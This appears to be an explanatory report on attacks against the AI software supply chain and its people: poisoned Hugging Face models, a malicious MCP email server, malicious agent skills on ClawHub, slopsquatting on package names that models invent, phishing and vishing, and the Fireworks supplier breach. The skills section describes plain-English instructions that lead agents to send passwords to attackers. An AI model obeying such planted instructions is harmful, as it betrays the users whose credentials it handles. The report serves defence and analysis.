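Pradhan and colleagues cite one scan that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, and another that found 14 among 12,793. The second rate is about nine times the first, probably because the teams selected and judged models differently.

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, containing code that stole credentials or gave attackers remote control. JFrog sells security scanning, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but even this count is small compared with the 1.4 million models users added that year.

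Some of the malicious files are probably tests or demonstrations. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had missed. SC Media reported that they resembled proofs of concept, and Hugging Face removed them. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes other files on Hugging Face with working backdoors.

An attack in May 2026 used a script instead of a poisoned model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The attacker changed the instructions to tell users to run a script. On Windows, the script secretly downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

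The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly" inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names fitting one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script.

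HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded in April. Five had "GGUF" in their names, so a careful user might have chosen them because GGUF is a safe format. A safe format protects against the model file, but not against a script stored beside it. A digital signature on OpenAI's real model could have exposed the copy, but only to users who checked for one.

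### Tool servers: a blind copy of every email

A tool server is a program that lets an AI assistant use another service, such as email or a database. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. For example, when a florist asks an assistant to email an invoice, the assistant passes the text and address to an email tool server, which sends the message. The server needs access to the email account and receives the full text of every message it sends.

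In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Idan Dardikman of the security company Koi warns that tool servers have the same privileges as the assistant but don't go through the checks companies make on other suppliers.

Koi Security found a malicious tool server named postmark-mcp on npm in September 2025. Its publisher had copied a genuine project from Postmark, an email delivery service. Fifteen versions worked as promised, and developers recommended the package to colleagues. The next version, 1.0.16, contained one extra line of code, which sent the publisher a blind copy of every email the server sent.

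The emails still arrived, and the recipients could not see the extra copy. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the exposed messages included password reset links and invoices.

ThaiCERT dates the malicious version to September 17, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded it as malware nine days later. A one-day waiting period was long enough to stop the bad Axios release but would have been too short to stop this one.

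The number of victims is uncertain. ThaiCERT gives 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package, while SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* gives 1,500 downloads a week. If both are right, either nearly all the downloads came in about a week or the weekly figure was not typical. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have leaked. Koi based this on weekly downloads, so it is little more than a guess. Removing the package from npm did not delete it from machines that already had it.

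Sites that list tool servers have not always checked them well. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers submitted a malicious test server to three such sites, and all three accepted it. One of them, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". The sites may have improved since then.

### Skills and editor extensions

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular task. A skill for booking train tickets might list the website to open and the program to install first. A malicious skill can list malware as the program to install, or include a plain-English instruction to send a file of passwords to the attacker. The second method resembles prompt injection, except that the user chose to install the text.

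In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, required only an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account. Attackers exploited this in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that they imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download counts to appear above the originals. The attackers' skills installed malware that stole API keys for AI models, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a weather assistant that stole API keys.

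Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%. A wider scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, and later reports put the total at 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces all 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which published 677, so the totals mostly reflect repeated uploads by a few attackers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the 703 malicious skills it studied, and finds that most did the same things as earlier malicious packages.

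Stricter counting gives smaller numbers. JFrog found 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and another site, Skills.sh, after removing many false alarms. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub by hand, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, and they counted a skill again if it reappeared under a new name or author. All of these figures count listings, and inflated download counts make it hard to estimate how many people installed a malicious skill.

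ClawHub now checks skills with VirusTotal, an automatic analysis of their code, and SkillSpector, a scanner for risks specific to agents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examines how these checks disagree. A language model also rates each skill on five points. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked at ClawHub's skills for software engineering in June 2026 and found that 68% had an "OK" for how they install things, while the rest had a note or a concern. SkillNet, a different marketplace, rated the safety of such skills as good or average but never poor, so its ratings are little help to someone choosing a skill.

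Malicious extensions for code editors have also reached many machines. JFrog counted 56 in 2025 on OpenVSX, a registry that serves Cursor and other editors. In October 2025, a program called GlassWorm compromised seven extensions, hid its code in invisible characters and stole developers' credentials to spread further. It reached about 35,800 installations, many more than the altered Claude Code extension that Cursor's users received a year later.

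### Packages that a language model made up

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a program that charts exam marks, and the answer includes a command to install one of these packages. Normally the command fails, but if an attacker has registered the package's name, it installs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

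In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. They gave 16 models programming questions, some from the forum Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

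Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, close to the rate for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with openly available weights, did about as well as the others.

Churilov's first results were higher because some correct code was counted as wrong. A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for using it in a program. In November, Churilov corrected for this difference and checked the names against the live registries, which cut the rates by about a fifth.

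All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of any of the five models. The registries block some of these names. The test did not cover models released since April or agents that can look up a package before recommending it. Such agents might do better.

Models make far more errors on some questions than on others. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented package names in 0% to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of tasks designed to provoke the mistake. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking how to use an npm package that does not exist, and 16 explained it as if it were real. The user supplied the false name in that test, so it measured how readily a model goes along with a mistake.

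Real attackers seem to have made only limited use of package names invented by language models. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and one of the 25 contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. This doesn't prove the attackers got the names from a language model, because many invented names differ from a real package's name by a single character, and attackers were registering misspellings long before chatbots existed.

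In the best-known cases, a researcher registered the invented package name before an attacker could. Aikido, a security company, describes a harmless package called huggingface-cli that had 30,000 downloads. Another invented name, react-codeshift, appeared in apparently AI-written instructions for coding agents, which people copied into 237 repositories. After an Aikido researcher claimed the name, the package still got a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following those instructions.

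A malicious campaign called PhantomRaven, which began in August 2025, used names of the kind that language models invent, and about 80 of its npm packages initially escaped detection. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that a malicious npm package called unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026. A download count doesn't show whether a person mistyped a name or a model suggested the package.

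Some reports also called an August 2026 npm campaign slopsquatting. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes attackers who created many accounts and published a few packages from each. Attackers can publish in bulk like this without knowing what language models recommend.

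## How do attackers deceive the people who hold access?

Social engineering lets an attacker choose a target, whereas an attacker who publishes a poisoned package or model has to hope that the right person installs it. The target is usually someone who can publish software, read customer records or log in to a company's cloud accounts. The attacker then normally makes a routine-sounding request, such as to open a link, install an update or read out a code.

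### A text message to an analytics firm

The breach at Mixpanel, which measured use of OpenAI's developer site, began with smishing (phishing by text message). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel detected the attack on November 8, 2025. Mixpanel did not publish the messages or say how employees responded. But it reset employees' passwords, ended active login sessions and replaced compromised credentials, so the attackers probably captured at least one employee's login.

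Work email usually passes through a filter that blocks known fake sites. A text message avoids that filter and often arrives on a personal phone that the employer doesn't monitor. The small screen also makes it harder to inspect a link before tapping it.

The attackers exported contact and account details but no API keys. OpenAI first wrote that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users. On December 19 it corrected this, saying the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-center tickets or logged in to the developer site.

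OpenAI warned of follow-up phishing. For example, a developer might receive an email saying that their company's API key will stop working tonight, with a link to a copy of OpenAI's login page. The records also listed each person's operating system, so an attacker would know whether to send a Mac program or a Windows one. OpenAI reminded users that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. It did not advise anyone to replace their keys, because none had leaked.

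OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services during the investigation and stopped using the company after reviewing the incident. It explained the decision only by saying that it holds suppliers to a high standard of security and privacy, and it began stricter reviews of its other suppliers. Dropping Mixpanel was probably easier than dropping a cloud host would have been, because website analytics are fairly easy to replace. The change stopped new data from going to Mixpanel but could not recover the data the attackers had already copied.

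### Two weeks of work on one maintainer

The attackers who poisoned Axios put far more effort into deceiving one person. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of the post-mortem by Jason Saayman, the package's lead maintainer.

About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, a group chat service, where they had filled channels with LinkedIn posts and what were probably fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. Then they scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend.

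During the meeting, Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer, and the attackers used it to steal the credentials for publishing Axios on npm.

When users began reporting the malicious versions at around 01:00 UTC on March 31, the attackers also used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another contributor noticed, warned the community and contacted npm. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared, but by then OpenAI's Mac signing pipeline had run one of them.

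The update was probably the least suspicious part of the attack. People often install updates for video software, and someone holding up a meeting has a reason to click quickly. After two weeks of friendly contact, Saayman also had little reason to doubt the people on the call.

Two-factor login didn't help because it protects only the login itself. Afterward, the website gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page, and malware on the same computer can copy that token. Feross Aboukhadijeh, chief executive of the security company Socket, told The Hacker News (2026) that trusted publishing, which removes the permanent npm token, would not have stopped the attack either. That is plausible, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's computer can often change the project's code and start an official release.

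Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons. The malware was a newer version of a program the group had used before, and the attackers' server had received connections from a VPN address the group had used.

Google had described nearly the same trick seven weeks earlier, in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026). The attackers used an executive's hijacked Telegram account to invite someone to a fake Zoom call. The victim reported seeing what looked like a deepfake of another company's chief executive, though the investigators could not confirm that AI had produced the video. The call then appeared to have a sound problem, and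 the page listed commands that would supposedly fix it. Most were harmless, but one installed malware.

The group approached many other maintainers in the spring of 2026, including those of Lodash, Fastify and dotenv. Pelle Wessman, who maintains the testing tool Mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast. The fake recording site displayed a technical error and a prompt to download an app. When he refused, the attackers asked him to paste a command into his terminal. He refused again, and they deleted their messages and cut off contact. Jean Burellier, who works on Node.js, declined a fake Teams update and suggested another time for the call, and the attackers removed him from their Slack workspaces.

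These refusals show that an alert person can stop the attack, even late in the process. But the attackers needed to deceive only one of these people. The count of failed attempts is also likely to be incomplete, since it depends on targets recognizing the trick and choosing to talk about it.

### Recruiters, applicants and fake AI products

A job offer gives an attacker a good excuse to send somebody a file. Programmers expect to receive and run code during an interview, often on their work computer. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* lists recruiters among the roles attackers played in the campaign against maintainers. SecurityWeek links the Axios deception to older campaigns, such as Operation Dream Job and Contagious Interview, in which the attackers posed as employers.

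Attackers also apply for jobs. In July 2024, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and passed background checks and four video interviews. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's company laptop began loading malware. The company reported that no data was lost.

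Staff at AI laboratories receive targeted phishing too. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed its employees an attachment containing malware. The disguise made sense because a company with so many users routinely receives complaints with attachments. OpenAI's filters stopped the messages sent to work addresses, but the group had also written to personal ones.

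Other attackers use an AI company's name to reach the public, as with the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. AI companies release products so often that an unfamiliar name or an unusual installation method doesn't look strange. People who want to try something new also may not wait to find the official page.

The Open Source Security Foundation issued a warning, also covered by Help Net Security, about attackers who impersonated a well-known Linux Foundation leader on Slack. They sent developers to a fake Google page that asked for a password and a verification code, then told them to install a "Google certificate". Computers use such certificates to decide which websites to trust, so once a developer installed the fake one, the attackers could intercept encrypted traffic without triggering the usual browser warning.

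### A call from the IT desk

Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by telephone. UNC6671, an extortion group that appeared in early 2026, hires people to make its calls. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call proceeds.

The attacker often calls an employee's personal mobile phone and claims to be from the company's IT desk. They say everyone has to switch to a new login method and tell the employee to open an enrollment page. The page's address combines the company's name with a word such as "passkey", and the page copies the company's single sign-on page, where staff log in once to reach all their applications.

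When the employee types a password into the copied login page, the attacker immediately enters it on the real one. The real page requires a second proof of identity, such as a six-digit code from an app or a text message. The employee thinks this is part of the enrollment and supplies the code, which the attacker also enters. The attacker then registers a new device on the account to get back in later without another call.

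One-time codes fail here because they only show that somebody has the employee's phone, not which website the employee is looking at. A thirty-second expiry gives very little protection against an attacker who uses the code within five seconds. Approving a login by tapping a button on the phone has the same weakness. The story about a new login method also helps hide the attack, because the employee expects to see alerts about changes to the account.

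Once inside, the attackers search for words like "confidential" and copy files with scripts. In one case they took more than a million files from a single company.

Google found in an August 2026 analysis that the group had dropped its original name, BlackFile, and now seemed to operate as Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. According to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* (2026), the callers had begun to fake their caller ID to show the real help desk's number. They also used stolen mailboxes to reset passwords for applications not covered by single sign-on, then deleted the confirmation emails.

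The group received over $10 million in Bitcoin between January and May. It typically demanded $1 million to $3 million, but often accepted 50% to 75% less. Its recent targets were mostly in finance and professional services, so the sums are weak evidence of what an AI company would pay. The method would work just as well on any company with the same kind of login.

A different group's calls reached Google, a major AI developer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) warned about callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. Two months later, Google added that in June similar activity had affected one of its own Salesforce databases, which held business contact information.

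### How well AI writes phishing messages

Personalized phishing messages used to take time to write, because the attacker had to read about each target first. The newest large trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), suggests that language models have removed most of that work. The researchers tested phishing emails on about 7,700 people. They started with only email addresses and used them to search the web for details about each person.

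Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) identifies the participants as employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig and reports that personalization nearly tripled the click rate. Phishing Tackle, which sells anti-phishing training, puts the cost at about three US cents per message, so an attacker could write to everybody in the trial for around $230. University staff tend to publish a lot about their work, which probably made it easier to find details for personalizing the messages than it would be at a secretive company. Many AI researchers also share such details in papers, talks and personal websites.

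Paubox (2026) describes a pilot at Brigham Young University in which 25 volunteers each read twelve text messages written for them personally, six by GPT-4 and six by students who had fifteen minutes for the task. The volunteers identified the AI's messages about half the time, no better than guessing. The pilot is weak evidence about real attacks because it had few participants and compared GPT-4 with students instead of professional criminals.

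*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts at phishing. Of the people who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for both personalized emails by experts and emails by a fully automated AI system, and 56% when a human helped the AI. The AI system's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

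The experiment had only 101 participants in four groups. If the groups were about equal, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The gap between ordinary and personal emails is much too large to dismiss, and it fits the German result. Personal details seem to matter more than whether a human or an AI wrote the message.

An earlier study of 9,000 people at a large university had a similar result. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals. The trials show that AI can match a skilled person at very low cost, but not that it is more persuasive. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may do better.

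### Does training help?

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a page that explains the mistake. This is called embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months in 2023.

The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups. When they clicked, four groups saw different kinds of training page and the fifth saw only an error message. Every group received the same range of emails, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of the emails' difficulty.

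Trained employees clicked less often, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. All staff must also take a yearly security course from KnowBe4, and people who had just finished it did no better than those who had taken it long before.

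One reason is that employees seldom read the training pages through. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up. The exercise may have worked, or conscientious people may be more likely to finish exercises and less likely to click. Among people who got a plain page of advice, each additional session they completed was associated with an 18.5% higher chance of clicking, perhaps because people who fall for more emails see the page more often.

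*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a result similar to the hospital one. The study followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing. In some cases it seemed to make them more vulnerable.

Defenders of training can reply that these studies mostly test bad training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university staff and found that the content of the training page shown to people who clicked made a difference. People who had clicked once were generally more likely to click the next time. This tendency largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotions or mental shortcuts, or clearly encouraged people to report suspicious messages. It grew slightly stronger when the page marked up the warning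 signs in the email. Because the university showed a page to everyone who clicked, the study can compare pages with one another but can't establish whether the best one is better than no training.

Another defense is that studies should measure reporting instead of clicks. Lain and colleagues also found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new campaigns quickly, and that they kept reporting over long periods without overwhelming the security team. Once someone reports a message, the company can delete it from every other mailbox, which can protect thousands of people even if some of them click. The San Diego researchers did not measure reporting, so their result can neither confirm nor rule out this benefit. Reporting would help less against a phone call or an email written for one person.

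BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where two of the researchers behind the German trial work, still recommends training but says it should include personalized attacks. It also advises companies to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to limit what an intruder can do with them. Ho and colleagues are more skeptical of training and suggest that a company with a limited budget would probably gain more from technical protection, such as hardware login keys. The evidence supports their doubts about whether training reduces clicks, but teaching staff where to report a strange message is cheap and worth keeping.

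### Login keys that only work on the real site

A passkey replaces the code that an employee can read out or type into the wrong page. It uses a standard called FIDO2 and can be stored on a phone, a laptop or a small hardware key.

When an employee registers a passkey with a website, the device creates a pair of linked keys for that website only. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays secret. When the employee logs in, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Each login uses a new number, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature.

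When an employee logs in with a passkey, the browser gives the device the site's address, so the check doesn't depend on the employee's judgment. If a caller directs an accountant to a perfect copy of the company's login page, the address is still different, so the device finds no passkey for it and signs nothing. Even an accountant who completely believes the caller has no code to give away. The signed data also includes the site's address, so the real site can reject a signature made for a fake one. Password managers offer weaker protection. They fill in a password only at the right address, but a determined user can still copy it by hand.

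Passkeys would have blocked the fake login pages that UNC6671 used, but only if the company no longer accepted codes as an alternative. Otherwise, the caller could still have asked for a code. A caller can also get around passkeys if the help desk resets accounts for anyone who claims to have lost a key.

They would not have protected Saayman, whose attackers took control of the computer itself. Other groups persuade people to hand over that control without using a fake login page. *Snow Flurries* (Glab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who posed as IT staff, contacted employees through Teams and led them to install malware. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that callers used similar deception to gain remote access at dozens of American organizations, including law firms.

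Passkeys also can't stop a user from approving a request they should refuse. In the Salesforce attacks, employees logged in properly and then gave a malicious app permission to read the data. Paganini (2026) reports in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* that three groups with suspected links to Russia misuse genuine login features against researchers, academics and officials. A fake employee like the one at KnowBe4 doesn't need to steal a login, because the company issues them one.

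## How does a breach at one AI supplier spread to its customers?

A company can give all its staff passkeys and pin every package, and still lose data when an attacker breaches one of its suppliers. Customers of Fireworks AI, an inference provider, lost data this way in October 2026. Fireworks (2026) announced in July that investors had valued it at $17.5 billion, and named Uber and Shopify among the companies that use it to train and run their own models. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig.

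A supplier that trains models holds much more data than one that only answers questions. A hotel chain that wants a model to reply to guests' emails in its usual style might give the provider thousands of old emails to train on, and these may stay in storage for months. A single guest's question can be answered in seconds and never stored. The data that Cursor, Uber and Notion lost was all in storage. Fireworks's inference service keeps no prompts or answers by default, and 杨 reports that the company found no sign that the attackers had seen any.

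### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to David, who summarizes the company's bulletins, the intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job gives a model a series of test tasks and scores the results. For example, a travel company's test of a booking assistant may need to search a real flight database, so the company stores the database's API key with Fireworks. The intruder could copy these keys and tokens and use them on systems that Fireworks doesn't run.

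Another intrusion followed on October 24, when the attacker reached Fireworks's research machines through the cloud company that hosted them. That company had suffered its own security incident the day before. A host can usually start, copy and reconfigure the machines it rents out, so an intruder with the host's access may not need any of the tenant's passwords. Fireworks has described only in general terms how the attacker got from the host to the research machines. The attacker then ran what Fireworks calls "an unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, and as of its November 9 update, it had seen no further successful attack on its customer-facing systems after October 25.

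Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, helped Fireworks with that update. The attackers had also reached invoices, billing addresses, account balances and descriptions of customers' projects, but not card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. Fireworks revoked the affected credentials and removed unneeded high-level permissions. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading training datasets themselves.

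### Cursor: from a read-only key to developers' laptops

Cursor shared records of its coding agent's work, called traces, with Fireworks for training. Fireworks's read-only key gave access to these traces. In *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor says that Fireworks exposed this key and that the whole attack stemmed from it.

A trace can contain anything the agent read. For example, if a developer asks why an app can't connect to its database, the agent may open the app's settings file, and the database password in that file becomes part of the trace. Cursor had failed to remove credentials from a small number of traces, and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed. The traces came only from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their code out of training.

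Most of the traces dated from 2025, but some of the credentials in them still worked, and the attacker used those to get into online business tools that Cursor's staff use. A customer's credentials would not normally give access to Cursor's own tools, so some of the traces probably came from Cursor's engineers, who presumably use the product too.

In those tools, the attacker found archived source code, support conversations, usage figures and summaries of some users' sessions with the coding agent. The attacker also found credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. People send support a key when it isn't working, and the key then stays in the ticket.

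The attacker used one stolen credential to change the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. A cache stores copies of files so that the marketplace doesn't have to fetch the original for every user. The attacker replaced the cached copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with altered ones, while the original stayed clean on Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Rojas points out that the altered copies also had the genuine extension's identifier. A signature check might have exposed them, but Cursor's editor doesn't check extensions' signatures.

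According to Cursor's *Security notice*, users were exposed from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, about 11 hours. Cursor reports that at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day, and fewer may have run the malware.

The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting access to the computer through SSH, a standard tool for remote login. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the computer accepts. Then it tried to switch on the computer's SSH service and open an outgoing connection that the attacker could use to get back in. Firewalls usually block incoming connections to a laptop but allow outgoing ones.

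This failed on most machines because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the editor normally lacks, and because the attacker had made mistakes in the code. The extension still sent the attacker the user's name, working folders and internet address, and the names of environment variables but not their values. The LiteLLM malware had copied the values too, so this attack probably did less harm on each machine. Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the attacker's key or the background scripts, which keep trying to connect about once a minute.

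The attacker never gained access to the separate system Cursor uses to ship its editor, or to the keys that sign its releases. Malware in an official update could have reached far more people than one altered extension did.

Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, and the company cancelled Fireworks's key and started to replace other credentials. Cursor doesn't date this discovery but places it before the extension attack in its account. The attacker therefore seems to have used one of the remaining credentials before Cursor replaced it. Cursor later replaced every credential on its internal systems, rebuilt the marketplace and redeployed all its production services. The attacker's last known attempt was on November 1, and Cursor blocked it.

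### Uber: nothing for the alarm to notice

On October 7, an attacker used a supplier's credentials to read driver's license images, names, addresses, dates of birth and license numbers in cloud storage that Uber had set up for the supplier's work. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) identifies the supplier as Fireworks. Uber did not name the supplier in its California notice, according to *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026), and TechCrunch identified it. Fireworks trains custom models for Uber, so the images may have been meant for a model that reads or checks licenses, though this is a guess.

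Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials and begun to contain it the day before. This evidently did not protect Uber's storage. Uber disconnected the storage only on October 9, after Fireworks warned it.

Uber's cloud security team managed the storage under the company's usual procedures, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*. But the attacker logged in with valid credentials and read files that the supplier was supposed to read, so no alert went off. The credentials did not give access to any other Uber systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), and the damage was limited to the storage.

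Early reports gave a much smaller number of victims. On November 13, Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) put it at about 7,870 people in three states, because some state notices list only local residents, such as 2,999 in Iowa. Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026) attributes the national total of 149,346 to a filing in Texas the same day. Uber wrote in its notice that it had not identified any misuse of the data. But it can't make the stolen data useless, as it could with a stolen key, because drivers' dates of birth don't change.

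### Notion: chats kept for a different purpose

Notion used Fireworks to run some of the openly available models that answer users' questions inside Notion, and to sort chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI (Notion, 2026). The exposed transcripts came from the Insights work. Many of those users probably didn't expect another company to sort their questions afterward.

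For the great majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. Notion calls these transcripts "unattributable", but their text can still identify people. For example, a manager's request for help with a dismissal letter could name the employee and the branch. The transcripts left out the results of tool calls (whatever the AI fetched from other places to answer a question), which probably removed a lot of sensitive material.

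Notion disconnected Fireworks on the morning of November 3 and deleted all its data there the next day. It advises affected customers to treat the chats as exposed and to replace any password or API key that someone pasted into one. A thief who finds a key that hasn't been replaced can use it to get into other systems, as Cursor's attacker did with the traces.

### Does one intrusion explain all three cases?

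David points out that none of the companies has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion led to all three cases. The October 24 intrusion can't have caused Uber's loss, which happened on October 7. Fireworks first contacted Notion on November 2, after both intrusions, so either could have exposed the chats. Cursor hasn't said when the attacker took its key.

Fireworks's first bulletin, on October 9, reported the theft of customers' keys and tokens but no evidence of access to datasets. The November update was the first to mention datasets. The early October intruder may therefore have taken Cursor's key along with the other secrets, and Notion's chats may have leaked later. But Fireworks may also have missed the access to datasets when it wrote the first bulletin.

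It's also unclear whether the same people carried out all the attacks. Fireworks attributes them to a group that steals access to AI models and sells it, a claim Bot Mutiny could not check. Such a group would not obviously want driver's licenses or hidden access to developers' laptops, though it may take whatever it finds. Several groups may also have used the stolen credentials, since Google's researchers have seen some groups in this trade specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to others, according to Greig.

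Fireworks has not explained how the attacker got the first internal credentials. A phishing call, a poisoned package or a key left in a public file would all fit the published facts. Knowing the cause would help other inference providers decide what to fix. Fireworks also hasn't said how many customers were affected, beyond calling the number "limited".

The published figures could still grow, because companies have already expanded their early accounts of the breach. Fireworks added datasets and unfinished models to its account after a month. Notion initially believed that the attackers had reached only artificial test data, but four days later Fireworks warned Notion that customer data might be involved. Cursor first named one altered version of the extension and later added another.

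### Salesloft Drift: permissions that stay open

Cursor and Uber had deliberately set up access for a supplier, but many other connections exist because somebody once clicked "allow". When a user connects an app through OAuth, the service typically gives the app an access token that expires quickly and a refresh token that the app can exchange for new access tokens. The connection may therefore last for years, even if the user has forgotten the app.

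In August 2025, thieves exploited such connections through Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and many connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. If a school asked a printer company's chatbot for a quote, for example, Drift could save the school's contact details for the sales team. To do this, Drift held a token for each business's Salesforce account.

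Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole customers' tokens, which they used to export records from Salesforce between August 8 and 18. Google's threat researchers, who call the group UNC6395, said more than 700 organizations may have been affected.

The attackers sent Salesforce valid tokens from Drift, a genuine app that each customer had already approved, so they didn't need to exploit a bug in Salesforce or fool anyone at the 700 organizations. The callers who attacked Salesforce customers earlier that summer, by contrast, had to persuade an employee at each company to approve a malicious app.

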